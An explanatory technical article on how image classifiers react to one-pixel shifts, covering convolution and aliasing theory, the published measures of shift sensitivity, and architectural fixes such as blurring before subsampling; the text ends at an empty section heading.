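# Measured sensitivity of image classifiers to one-pixel translations

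## What a one-pixel shift is and why classifiers were expected to ignore it

An image classifier assigns a picture a probability for each label on a fixed list, with labels such as "golf ball" or "pineapple". Some classifiers change their answer when the picture moves by a single pixel, which is too little for a person to notice. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed this with a photograph of a Kuvasz, a large white dog. They placed the photograph on a larger canvas, filled the empty area around it with a simple automatic method, and moved the photograph vertically in small steps. At each position they recorded the probability that the 134-layer network InceptionResNetV2 gave to the correct label. That probability dropped abruptly between some positions only one pixel apart. Slightly enlarging a picture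 labelled "lotion" had the same effect, and so did the barely visible movement of a polar bear between frames of a BBC film.

Newer networks have the same weakness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut 32 overlapping windows from one picture of a golf ball, moving the window only sideways. DINOv2, a model trained on a very large image collection, gave markedly different probabilities for "golf ball" across the windows, although the whole ball was visible in all of them.

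Researchers had reason to expect image classifiers to ignore a one-pixel shift. The design of these networks seemed to prevent such a small shift from causing a jump in the output, and the usual way of training them seemed to provide a second safeguard.

### How a convolutional network processes a picture

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore contains about 150,000 numbers. Moving the picture one pixel to the right moves every number one column over. A viewer sees no difference, but wherever the picture has any texture, the number at a given place in the grid changes. A classifier's insensitivity to shifts therefore has to come from its design or its training.

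Most research on this subject examines convolutional networks, which process images with small grids of weights called filters, often three by three. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds the products. It repeats this with the same filter at every position, and the sums form a new grid called a feature map. This operation is convolution. The map's values are high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. Each layer contains many filters and produces one feature map per filter. Between layers, the network applies a simple function to each value separately, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The next layer's filters run over the stack of maps, so deeper layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

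Full-size maps at every layer would take a great deal of computation, so most networks shrink them. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two positions at a time, and the resulting map keeps only every second value in each direction. Max pooling keeps only the largest value within a small window. Designers usually combine it with a stride, so a two-by-two window that moves two positions at a time leaves a quarter of the values. Many networks, including InceptionResNetV2, use global average pooling near the end, which replaces each remaining feature map with the average of its values. This leaves one number per map and no record of where in the picture the pattern was. A final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these averages and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The class with the highest probability is the top-1 prediction.

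Most of the training and test images come from two labelled datasets. The standard version of ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them as narrow as a single dog breed, such as the Kuvasz. CIFAR-10 contains images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and its small size lets researchers train many networks under controlled conditions with little computation.

### Why convolution seemed to guarantee invariance

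Write I for a picture and T(I, Δ) for the same picture moved by Δ pixels. A feature map F is equivariant if moving the picture moves the map by the same amount:

F(T(I, Δ)) = T(F(I), Δ)

A classifier f is invariant if moving the picture leaves its output as it was:

f(T(I, Δ)) = f(I)

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) distinguishes between equivariance in a network's feature maps, which should move with the object, and invariance in its final label, which should stay the same when the object moves.

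Convolution with a stride of 1 is equivariant. For a single row of pixels, the filter's output at position x is y(x) = Σ w(u) I(x + u), where the w(u) are the weights. Moving the row by Δ replaces I(x + u) with I(x + u − Δ). Because the weights are the same at every position, the output becomes y(x − Δ), which is the old output moved by Δ. ReLU also applies the same function at every position, so any stack of these layers is equivariant too. Global average pooling then turns equivariance into invariance, because a shifted map contains the same numbers in different places, and their average does not depend on their order. Azulay and Weiss give this argument as a short proof and call it trivial.

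For example, a filter that adds to each value double the value to its right turns the row 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 6, 5, 1, 0, 0, which sums to 12. If the row moves one place to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, the output becomes 0, 0, 6, 5, 1, 0. The sum is still 12, so the average is unchanged too, and a classifier that receives only the average cannot react to the shift.

The proof needs two conditions that real networks and real photographs often fail to meet. First, the pattern has to stay inside the frame, with nothing important entering or leaving at the edges. Second, the network has to use a stride of 1. With a stride of 2, the network in the example keeps only the first, third and fifth outputs, and their sum is 5 before the shift and 7 after it. Signal engineers call this kind of distortion aliasing. Nearly every network used on full-size photographs has strides greater than 1,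 so the proof never strictly applied to them, but the intuition behind it was strong enough that many people assumed the architecture provided invariance automatically.

### The neocognitron

The intuition that a shift shouldn't matter is older than modern networks. Azulay and Weiss trace it to the neocognitron, a network that Kunihiko Fukushima modeled on the visual cortex and that later inspired convolutional networks. His earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. He designed the neocognitron to fix this, and the subtitle of *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes pattern recognition "unaffected by shift in position".

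The network alternates two kinds of layer. In the first, each group of cells detects a particular feature, and every cell in the group has the same input connections, shifted to a different position. A filter and its feature map are arranged the same way today. In the second, each cell takes input from a small neighbourhood of the first layer and responds strongly if at least one cell there does. If the pattern moves a little, a neighbouring cell in the first layer responds instead, and the cell in the second layer keeps responding. Each repetition of the pair adds some tolerance to movement, until a single cell in the last layer covers the whole input.

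Fukushima tested the design in a computer simulation with a 16 by 16 input grid. He trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, presenting each one 20 times in randomly varied positions. After training, each digit activated only one cell in the last layer, and Fukushima reported that a shift in position did not affect this response "at all". He noted that training with the digits always in the same place would also have worked, and would generally have been easier, so his claim about the design did not depend on varying their positions during training.

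The paper supports this strong claim only with examples and gives no error rate over a set of shifts. Its introduction describes the response more cautiously, as "little affected" by position. The network still learned to tell digits apart when there were ten instead of five, but only after skilful tuning, and small deviations in the settings had a critical influence on the result. The neocognitron also subsamples, going from 16 by 16 cells at the input to one per group at the end, and the proof for convolution and pooling stops applying at that step. Fukushima had a good argument for tolerance to small shifts and a handful of cases in which the tolerance was complete.

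### Training on random crops

The second reason for expecting invariance is that the network might learn it from examples, even if the architecture doesn't guarantee it. The usual training procedure includes data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures as well as, or instead of, the originals. In the standard ImageNet protocol, as Shifman and Weiss describe it, engineers resize a picture to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out a window of 224 by 224. During training they commonly vary the position of the window, so the network receives shifted views of the same picture.

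A window of that size fits into the larger picture at 33 positions in each direction, or 1,089 in total. Many of these crops are shifted from one another by exactly one pixel, and all of them carry the same label. A network that recognised a dog in one crop but not in the next would be making an error on its own training data, and training reduces such errors. Azulay and Weiss asked why a network that was as likely to be trained on an image as on the same image shifted by one pixel did not learn to treat the two alike. According to the published descriptions, all three networks they first tested had been trained with data augmentation.

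Shifman and Weiss describe a current view that a sufficiently large and varied training set, possibly combined with augmentation, will teach networks to be robust without any special design. Developers have trained some of these networks on as many as five billion images.

### Full and partial invariance

The architectural argument implies what Azulay and Weiss call full invariance, which holds for any image, including images unlike anything in the training set. The training argument implies only what they call partial invariance, which is limited to images like those in the training set.

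Their example of full invariance is a classifier whose only input is the picture's power spectrum. The power spectrum records how strongly each spatial frequency is present, from broad gradients to fine texture, but omits the phase, which determines where the corresponding waves sit in the frame. When a picture of width N moves sideways by Δ pixels, and the pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other, the component at frequency k is multiplied by e^(−2πikΔ/N). This factor has magnitude 1, so it changes only the phase. The classifier therefore receives the same input before and after the shift and must give the same output, regardless of its training. However, quite different pictures can share a power spectrum, and such a classifier cannot tell them apart.

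The example of partial invariance is a support vector machine trained with augmentation. A support vector machine is an older type of classifier that separates the classes by a boundary set as far as possible from the nearest training examples. It has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours or how pictures can shift. Augmentation adds shifted copies of the training pictures, and the classifier can learn to label those copies alike. This will probably extend to new pictures that resemble the training pictures, but there is no reason to expect it to extend to other kinds.

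A convolutional network with a stride of 1 and global pooling would be fully invariant, apart from effects at the edges. Training on random crops guarantees less, because it encourages stable answers on the training pictures, and a network can achieve this fully without being stable on any others. A single picture can refute full invariance, as the Kuvasz photograph does for InceptionResNetV2. Partial invariance can only be judged over a set of pictures, and the result may depend on the set.

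### One-pixel shifts and one-pixel attacks

A one-pixel shift is different from a one-pixel attack, in which someone changes the colour of one pixel and leaves the others as they were. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) looked for such pixels with differential evolution, a search method that generates new candidates from earlier ones and keeps the better ones. Each search began with 400 candidates, each specifying a position and a colour, and produced 400 more per round for up to 100 rounds, or about 40,000 trial edits at most. The attack succeeded on 16.04% of ImageNet test images for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and on 22.6% to 35.2% of the original CIFAR-10 test images, depending on the network.

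A one-pixel shift moves every pixel without recolouring any, nearly the reverse of a one-pixel attack. The result is a picture that a camera could have taken after a very slight turn. One-pixel attacks belong to the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a network fail, often by adding a faint pattern computed from the network's weights. In the basic shift test, the experimenter chooses the displacement beforehand or at random, without consulting the network. Some studies do search for the most damaging shift within a small range, but they can vary only its distance and direction. Percentages from attacks and basic shift tests are therefore not comparable, because the attack figures of Su and colleagues count the pictures for which at least one of thousands of edits succeeded, while a basic shift test tries only one displacement.

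## How the sensitivity is measured

A shift test compares a classifier's outputs for an image and a shifted copy. The two images differ at their edges as well as in position. When the contents move one pixel to the right, the rightmost column is lost and the empty column on the left has to be filled. Researchers have filled it in several ways, and this choice explains part of the variation in published results.

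### Making a shifted pair

The crop shift is the method closest to moving a camera slightly. Shifman and Weiss move the 224 by 224 window of the standard ImageNet procedure by one pixel, so a sideways shift removes a column of the scene at one edge and adds a new one at the other. The object keeps its size, and every pixel comes from the photograph. A sideways shift brings in 224 new pixels out of 50,176 and a diagonal shift brings in 447, less than 1% of the picture in either case.

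Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) point out in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* that even this strip can change the output of a network that never subsamples, because each layer amplifies small differences near the border and spreads them further across the picture. With a larger crop shift, part of the object may leave the frame, and a new label may then be reasonable. Shifman and Weiss avoided this by drawing their 1,000 test pictures from those in which the object stays inside every possible window. Azulay and Weiss did not select pictures this way. They picked a square of random size and position, following a published rule for training crops, resized it to 224 by 224, and moved the square one pixel diagonally.

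In their embedding protocol, Azulay and Weiss shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at a random position on a black 224 by 224 canvas, and then moved it by one pixel. The whole photograph stays in the frame. However, the object is much smaller than usual, the shrinking removes fine detail, and a hard black edge surrounds the photograph (though some ImageNet photographs already have black borders). In a second version, they replaced each black pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels from the photograph, a simple form of inpainting. This softens the edge, but the surroundings are still artificial and the object is still small.

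Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, objected that the networks in such tests had trained on ordinary pictures, without shrinking or borders, so the test pictures differed from the training pictures in more than the object's position. The objection is fair, but a change of label within a pair still shows sensitivity to position, since both pictures have the same border and the same reduced size. A high flip rate on embedded pictures is therefore evidence against full invariance, but because of the mismatch with training, it is little evidence of how often ordinary photographs are affected.

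Gunasekar's own protocol removes the mismatch by using the same canvas for training and testing. It surrounds each 32 by 32 CIFAR picture with 8 extra pixels on every side, in the average colour of the training set, and enlarges the result from 48 by 48 to 224 by 224. The picture can then move up to 8 pixels in any direction without losing content or changing size. The plain border is still artificial, but the networks are trained with it, and Gunasekar found that their ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. However, researchers have to train every network from scratch, so they cannot use the protocol to test networks that are already trained. The enlargement also makes one CIFAR pixel about 4.7 pixels wide at the network's input.

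A cyclic shift avoids the problem of the empty column by moving the pixels from one edge to the opposite one. For a picture of height H and width W, shifted by a rows and b columns, the new value at row y and column x is

T(I, (a, b))[y, x] = I[(y − a) mod H, (x − b) mod W]

where "mod" makes the count start again at the edge. Both pictures contain exactly the same pixel values. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* uses cyclic shifts for CIFAR-10, together with convolutions that also wrap around the edges, because any remaining sensitivity must then come from the network itself. The cost is a seam where two unrelated edges of the scene meet. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, describe the result as unrealistic for most photographs, but note two exceptions. An object moving over a uniform background looks the same as a cyclic shift of the whole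 frame, and a 360-degree panorama really does wrap around horizontally.

All of these protocols normally shift the image by whole pixels, but a moving camera rarely does. Michaeli and colleagues therefore also tested half-pixel shifts by enlarging the picture by a factor of two, moving it by one pixel, and reducing it again. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested a network designed to be invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts. It kept its label in 100% of tests with those shifts but in only 94.0% of tests with half-pixel shifts.

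### Changes of label and changes of probability

Azulay and Weiss scored each network in two ways. Write f(I) for the top-1 prediction on picture I, and p(c, I) for the probability that the network gives to class c. The flip rate over N pictures is

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(I) ≠ f(T(I, Δ))]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The mean absolute change follows the class that was on top before the shift, c = f(I):

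mean absolute change = (1/N) Σ |p(c, I) − p(c, T(I, Δ))|

The flip rate and the mean absolute change in probability capture different effects. Suppose a network gives "Kuvasz" a probability of 0.51 and "Samoyed" 0.49, and a shift reverses the two numbers. The label flips, although each probability has moved by only 0.02. For another picture, the probability of "Kuvasz" falls from 0.95 to 0.55 but the label stays the same. The flip rate doesn't count this change, though it matters a good deal to anyone who uses the probability to decide whether to trust the answer. Azulay and Weiss reported the mean absolute change partly to rule out that most flips were near-ties like the first example.

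Near-ties cannot explain every flip. In an example from *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), a cyclic shift of two pixels changed the answer of a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, from "yes" to "no". The probability made large jumps as the offset varied, rather than staying near 0.5.

Changes in probability are hard to compare across networks because networks differ in calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match the share of answers that are right. An overconfident network may give nearly every answer a probability of 0.99, while an equally accurate one rarely goes above 0.7, so the same disturbance inside the two networks would produce different changes in probability. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, left probabilities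 out of their scores for this reason. The flip rate avoids this problem because rescaling the scores without changing their order does not change the top class.

The supplement to *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* uses a third measure, the standard deviation of the correct class's probability over all possible shifts of a picture. This gives one number per picture, so it shows whether the instability comes from a few pictures or from most of them.

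### Consistency and worst-case robustness

Many later papers report consistency, for which a higher score is better. Shifman and Weiss define it as

consistency = E[f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))]

where E is the average over pictures and over randomly drawn shifts, and the expression in brackets counts as 1 when the two labels agree. In words, however, they describe consistency as the probability that a random shift will change the output, which is the opposite. Michaeli and colleagues make the same slip in their text, while their results count the predictions that did not change. The formula gives the intended meaning in both cases. For the same pictures and shifts, consistency is simply 1 minus the flip rate.

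*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* defines consistency a little differently, by shifting both pictures at random:

consistency = E[f(T(I, Δ₁)) = f(T(I, Δ₂))]

Comparing two random positions doesn't favour the original position, and it usually gives a lower score than comparing shifted positions with the original. If a network labels a picture "dog" at 90% of positions, including the original one, and "wolf" at the other 10%, comparison with the original gives a consistency of 90%, while two random positions agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If both crops come at random from the 33 positions that the standard ImageNet procedure allows in each direction, they lie 11 pixels apart on average along each axis, so the score is a poor measure of sensitivity to one-pixel shifts in particular.

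Shifman and Weiss's second score allows an adversary to choose the shift:

worst-case robustness = E[min over Δ of (f(I) = f(T(I, Δ)))]

The minimum is 1 if the label stays the same under every shift in the allowed set, and 0 otherwise. The average is now over pictures only.

An invented example shows how the two scores differ. Ten pictures are each moved one pixel in all eight directions, including the diagonals, which gives 80 comparisons, and the label changes in four of them. Consistency is 76/80, or 95%, wherever those four changes occur. Worst-case robustness is 90% if all four belong to the same picture, because the other nine keep their labels under every shift, but 60% if they belong to four different pictures, because only six do.

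| How the four changes fall | Consistency | Worst-case robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One picture changes label at four shifts | 95% | 90% |
| Four pictures change label at one shift each | 95% | 60% |

In general, with K equally likely shifts and a consistency of C, worst-case robustness R must lie within

1 − K(1 − C) ≤ R ≤ C

The lower limit applies when no picture fails at more than one shift, and the upper limit applies when every picture that fails does so at all K shifts. Shifman and Weiss's one-pixel results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fall between the two, with 94.5% consistency and 86.45% worst-case robustness. If the random shifts covered the eight neighbouring positions equally, the pictures that changed label did so at about three of the eight positions on average.

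Allowing more shifts can lower worst-case robustness but never raise it, while consistency may stay about the same. With 168 shifts, consistency can be 95% even if worst-case robustness is zero, because each picture could change label at eight or nine shifts and keep it at all the others. A low worst-case score therefore doesn't mean that a typical shift is likely to change the label. Worst-case robustness is the more relevant measure when someone can try many positions. Michaeli and colleagues give the example of a person moving about in front of a face scanner until it finds a match.

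Michaeli and colleagues use a related score, adversarial accuracy, which is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly at every shift in the set. A picture that gets the same wrong label at every shift counts as a failure for adversarial accuracy but as a success for Shifman and Weiss's worst-case robustness, although they treat the two as the same measure.

### Sequences of frames

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a benchmark, ImageNet-P, from short sequences of frames. In the translation sequences, an ImageNet picture slides from right to left one pixel at a time for more than 30 frames. The score compares each frame with the one before it. For m sequences of n frames, it is

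flip probability = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)]

where xᵢ,ⱼ is frame j of sequence i, and j runs from 2 to n. Every comparison is thus a one-pixel test, but at a range of starting positions. Comparing neighbouring frames also means that a lasting change counts only once. If a label changes halfway through a sequence of 31 frames and then stays at its new value, the flip probability is 1 in 30, or about 3%. Comparing every frame with the first would give 50%.

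Hendrycks and Dietterich use "flip rate" to mean a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, rather than the flip probability itself. Their benchmark includes translation and nine other disturbances, such as noise and blur, and the division puts them on a common scale because some are harder to withstand than others. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* reports an average flip rate of 7.92% for ResNet-50 across the ten disturbances before the division and 57.99% after it.

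### Comparing features instead of labels

A shift that doesn't change the label may still change the network's features, the vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers passed to its final layer. Many developers remove that layer from a trained network and feed the features into another system.

Shifman and Weiss use retrieval to decide when a picture's features have changed too much. They search 1,300 other pictures of the same class for the one whose features are most similar to the test picture's, then shift the test picture by one pixel and search again. If the second search returns a different picture, they count this as a change. The formulas for consistency and worst-case robustness stay the same, with the retrieved picture in place of the label.

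Checking whether the nearest neighbour stays the same is a much stricter test than checking the label. All the candidates belong to one class, so many of them may be almost equally similar to the test picture, and a small change in the features can be enough to swap the first and the second. For DINOv2, worst-case robustness to one-pixel shifts was 93.45% for labels and 62.42% for the nearest neighbour. The second figure is the source of the statement that a one-pixel shift can affect about 40% of pictures. For those pictures, the worst of several shifts changes the retrieved neighbour but usually not the label.

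Other researchers measure the distance between outputs directly. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, placed handwritten digits on a black frame of 40 by 40 pixels and moved them by up to 10 pixels in each direction. With v(I) for the network's vector of class scores, the sensitivity to a shift of a and b pixels is

S(a, b) = ‖v(I) − v(T(I, (a, b)))‖ / m

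The numerator is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors, and m is the median distance between the score vectors of different classes. A value of 0 means that the output has not changed, and a value of 1 means that it has changed as much as it typically would if the digit were replaced by one from another class. Kauderer-Abrams displays the values as a translation-sensitivity map, a square in which each cell represents one shift and its brightness shows the value averaged over many digits of the same class. To compare networks on a single graph, he also averages all the cells at the same distance from the centre. This hides differences in sensitivity between directions, which most of the maps showed.

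Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021), in *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, used the same range of shifts, which gives 21 by 21 or 441 positions, but replaced the distance with cosine similarity:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors u and v point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so unlike Euclidean distance, it is higher for a more stable network. Myburgh and colleagues wanted to compare layers within a network, and the values in different layers can differ greatly in size, which affects Euclidean distance but not cosine similarity. Neither measure allows a fair comparison between vectors with different numbers of entries. As the number of entries grows, Euclidean distance tends to rise and cosine similarity tends to fall, even if the networks are equally stable. The maps are mainly useful for studying larger shifts,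 since only the eight cells around the centre represent one-pixel shifts.

A similar approach works for feature maps inside a network, where the desired property is equivariance. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* enlarges the feature maps to the size of the image, then compares the feature maps of the shifted image, F(T(I, Δ)), with the shifted feature maps of the original image, T(F(I), Δ).

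A distance between internal representations needs a reference value to be meaningful. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) provides one for vision-language models and reports the drift in their representations separately from changes in their answers. In one set of results, translation caused a drift of 0.033, about a tenth of the control value of 0.314.

### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

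Two papers may both report "consistency" or "robustness to shifts" and still have run quite different tests:

| Source | Shift | What the score compares | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azulay and Weiss | One pixel, by crop or embedding | The pictures before and after one shift | 1,000 random ImageNet pictures |
| *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* | Cyclic on CIFAR-10, crop on ImageNet | Two random positions | Both validation sets |
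| Hendrycks and Dietterich | One pixel per frame | Neighbouring frames | Sequences made from ImageNet validation pictures |
| Chaman and Dokmanić | Cyclic, up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet | A picture and its shifted copy | CIFAR-10 test set, ImageNet validation set |
| Michaeli and colleagues, adversarial accuracy | Cyclic, 1 to 31 whole pixels along each axis | The correct label and the labels at all 961 positions | ImageNet validation set |
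| Shifman and Weiss | Crop, up to 1, 3, 5 or 9 pixels | The original and a random or worst-case shift | 1,000 ImageNet pictures with the object always in view |

Whether a network gets a perfect score can depend on the kind of shift. Chaman and Dokmanić designed a network that scored 100% on CIFAR-10 under cyclic shifts with wrap-around convolutions. A version with ordinary convolutions scored 95.12% when they added a black border to the images and took random crops. The range of the shifts also matters, even when their number stays the same. Michaeli and Soudry tested one unmodified network on two grids of 169 positions. Its adversarial accuracy was 50.9% on the grid of whole-pixel steps and 52.9% on the grid of half-pixel steps. Accuracy was probably higher on the half-pixel grid because it extends only three pixels from the centre instead of six.

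The measured sensitivity also depends on which pictures are used. Shifman and Weiss left out photographs in which the object might be cut off. This removes cases in which a change of label would be understandable, but the remaining pictures are not a random sample of ImageNet. A flip rate of 10% measured on 1,000 random pictures has a standard error of about one percentage point, so small differences between separate samples may be due to chance.

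Consistency also has to be read together with accuracy, because a classifier that labels every picture "golf ball" has a consistency of 100%, a worst-case robustness of 100% and a mean absolute change of zero. Chaman and Dokmanić's network was perfectly consistent before any training, when its weights were random and its labels were useless. After training, it remained 100% consistent on CIFAR-10 pictures turned upside down, although it labelled only about 45% of them correctly.

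Some researchers use scores that count only correct labels instead. Gunasekar measures accuracy on shifted test sets, and Michaeli and colleagues' adversarial accuracy counts a picture only if the network labels it correctly at every position. On an ImageNet test set with equally frequent classes, the classifier that always predicts "golf ball" would score 0.1% on either measure. These scores need to be compared with ordinary accuracy too, because a network that labels 70% of the unshifted pictures correctly cannot exceed 70% adversarial accuracy if the tested positions include the unshifted one, however stable its labels are.

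## What sampling theory predicts, and what happens inside the network

Convolution followed by global average pooling is guaranteed to ignore a shift only if the network keeps every value of its feature maps. Zhang's *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* shows what can happen when the network keeps only every second value. Max pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one place, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The average of the output doubles from 0.5 to 1, so even a classifier that receives only this average gets a different input.

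Max pooling combines two steps, and only the second breaks shift equivariance. The first step takes the larger of two neighbours at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The second step discards every other value. Before the shift it keeps 0, 1, 0, 1, and after the shift it keeps the other four values, which are all 1. A convolution with a stride of 2 likewise splits into an equivariant convolution and a subsampling step.

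### Why a stride breaks invariance

Engineers knew about this problem long before modern image classifiers. Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues studied it in wavelet transforms, which use filters and subsampling to split a signal into bands of coarse and fine detail (*Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, 1992). They chose a signal for which the transform gave a single non-zero number. When they moved the signal by one sample, non-zero numbers appeared throughout all the bands. They warned that "we cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and subsampling", except for shifts that are multiples of every subsampling factor.

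The strides in a deep network multiply. Five strides of 2 make a total stride of 32, so a shift of 32 pixels moves the last feature map by exactly one position. A one-pixel shift would have to move it by 1/32 of a position, which a grid of whole positions cannot represent. With a total stride of N, exact equivariance is guaranteed for one in N shifts along each axis, or one in N² shifts in two dimensions. Azulay and Weiss put the total stride of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, which leaves one shift in 3,600 and excludes all one-pixel shifts. The network may still give the same label after a shift without this guarantee, so the fraction is not a flip rate.

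Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, begin with a large stride. They cut the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a vector. Michaeli and Soudry point out that this is the same as a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width. Moving the picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. The standard design also adds a code for each patch's position in the frame, so even a shift by a whole patch is not guaranteed to leave the output unchanged.

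### Shiftable feature maps

A subsampled map can lose exact equivariance without losing any information. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of the row 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Max pooling with a stride of 2 gives 1, 3, 5 before a one-place shift and 2, 4, 6 after it. The second row is not a shifted copy of the first, so equivariance fails. But each new value is halfway between two old ones, so it could have been calculated from them. The missing values cannot be calculated for the row of zeros and ones above, because they are all 1 and the output 0, 1, 0, 1 is not enough to determine that.

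Simoncelli and colleagues call a subsampled map "shiftable" if the values it kept are enough to calculate the response at any position in between. Azulay and Weiss write this condition as

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

where r(x) is the full map's value at position x, the xᵢ are the positions that survive subsampling, and B is a fixed function that sets how much each surviving value contributes at a given distance. They then prove that global pooling of a shiftable map is invariant. Adding up the full map gives

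Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

Here K is the sum of B over all positions, which is the same for every xᵢ. The sum of the surviving values therefore equals the sum of the full map divided by K. A shift does not change the sum of the full map, by the earlier proof for a stride of 1, so it does not change the sum of the surviving values either.

According to the sampling theorem, a basic result of signal processing, a map is shiftable when the sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the map, so with a stride of 2 no wave in the map can repeat more often than every four pixels. Subsampling turns a finer wave into a false, coarser one. When the picture moves, the false wave moves by the wrong distance and sometimes in the wrong direction, as a wheel in a film can seem to turn backwards.

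For a single stride of 2, the error in the sum is the difference between the sums over the even and odd positions, which is the first value minus the second plus the third and so on. This alternating total measures the finest wave that the grid can hold, and Chaman and Dokmanić derive the same result with Fourier transforms. For the row 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the alternating total is −2, the difference between the sum of 2 before the shift and the sum of 4 after it.

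Whether a map is shiftable depends on how sharply its filters respond. With a stride of 2, a filter that responds to a dog's eye only when it is exactly in the centre of the filter's field will detect an eye on an even pixel and miss one on an odd pixel. A filter that also responds to slightly off-centre eyes gives different individual values in the two cases, but the sum of those values across the map can stay the same.

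### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur the signal before subsampling it. A blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors, which weakens or removes the fine waves. For example, a filter with the weights 1, 2, 1 removes the alternating wave 1, −1, 1, −1 because the weighted values cancel.

Zhang builds this into a network with an operation called BlurPool. Max pooling then takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and discards every other value. In the example with eight numbers, the output becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. The two outputs still differ, but both now average 0.75. For a convolution with a stride of 2, the network runs the convolution and ReLU at every position and then applies BlurPool. Early networks used average pooling, which blurs mildly, but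 designers moved to max pooling because it gave better results on recognition tasks. BlurPool lets them combine max pooling with blurring. It also adds fairly little computing time, 12.3% with the largest filter in a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10.

If a network consisted only of convolutions, sufficient blurring would be a complete solution. But ReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and Azulay and Weiss show with a small example that this can undo the effect of the blur:

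| Step | Original row | Row moved by one place | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Remove values below 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0 and 6 |

The blur works as intended up to the third step, where both sums are 8. But the individual values differ, and the threshold acts on each one separately, so it removes both 4s from the first row but leaves the 6 in the second. A real network would subtract a bias of 5 before ReLU, leaving 1 instead of 6, but the sums would still differ.

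Stronger blurring does not solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss repeat the example with an ideal filter, which removes every frequency above the limit and leaves the others untouched. After subsampling, one row contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while the largest values in the other row are two adjacent entries of about 0.64. Both rows sum to exactly 1, but a threshold of 0.8 leaves the first unchanged and sets every value in the second to zero.

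ReLU puts a sharp corner into a smooth wave, and a sharp corner contains arbitrarily high frequencies. Blurring one layer therefore doesn't prevent the next ReLU from creating new fine detail. Whether the final features are shiftable depends on the weights and biases the network learns. In trained ImageNet networks, BlurPool reduces sensitivity to one-pixel shifts but does not remove it.

Two other designs do give a guarantee, at least for cyclic shifts. Michaeli and colleagues replace ReLU-like functions with a quadratic polynomial. Squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, so the network can move to a finer grid, apply the polynomial, remove the frequencies too high for the original grid, and return to that grid without aliasing. They prove the resulting network is invariant to cyclic shifts of any size, including fractions of a pixel. Michaeli and Soudry kept the usual activation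 function in their transformer because a polynomial reduced accuracy significantly. The transformer's consistency under whole-pixel cyclic shifts was 99.2% to 99.5% instead of 100%.

Chaman and Dokmanić leave the aliasing in place and change which values the network keeps. A stride of 2 in two dimensions gives four possible grids, and their network keeps the one whose values have the largest total energy. In the example with eight numbers, it keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift. ReLU then receives the same numbers in both cases, so its output is also the same. The method fails for shifts of a fraction of a pixel, because they produce values that were on none of the original grids. This is why a transformer that Michaeli and Soudry built with this method lost its perfect consistency under half-pixel shifts.

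### Tests inside trained networks

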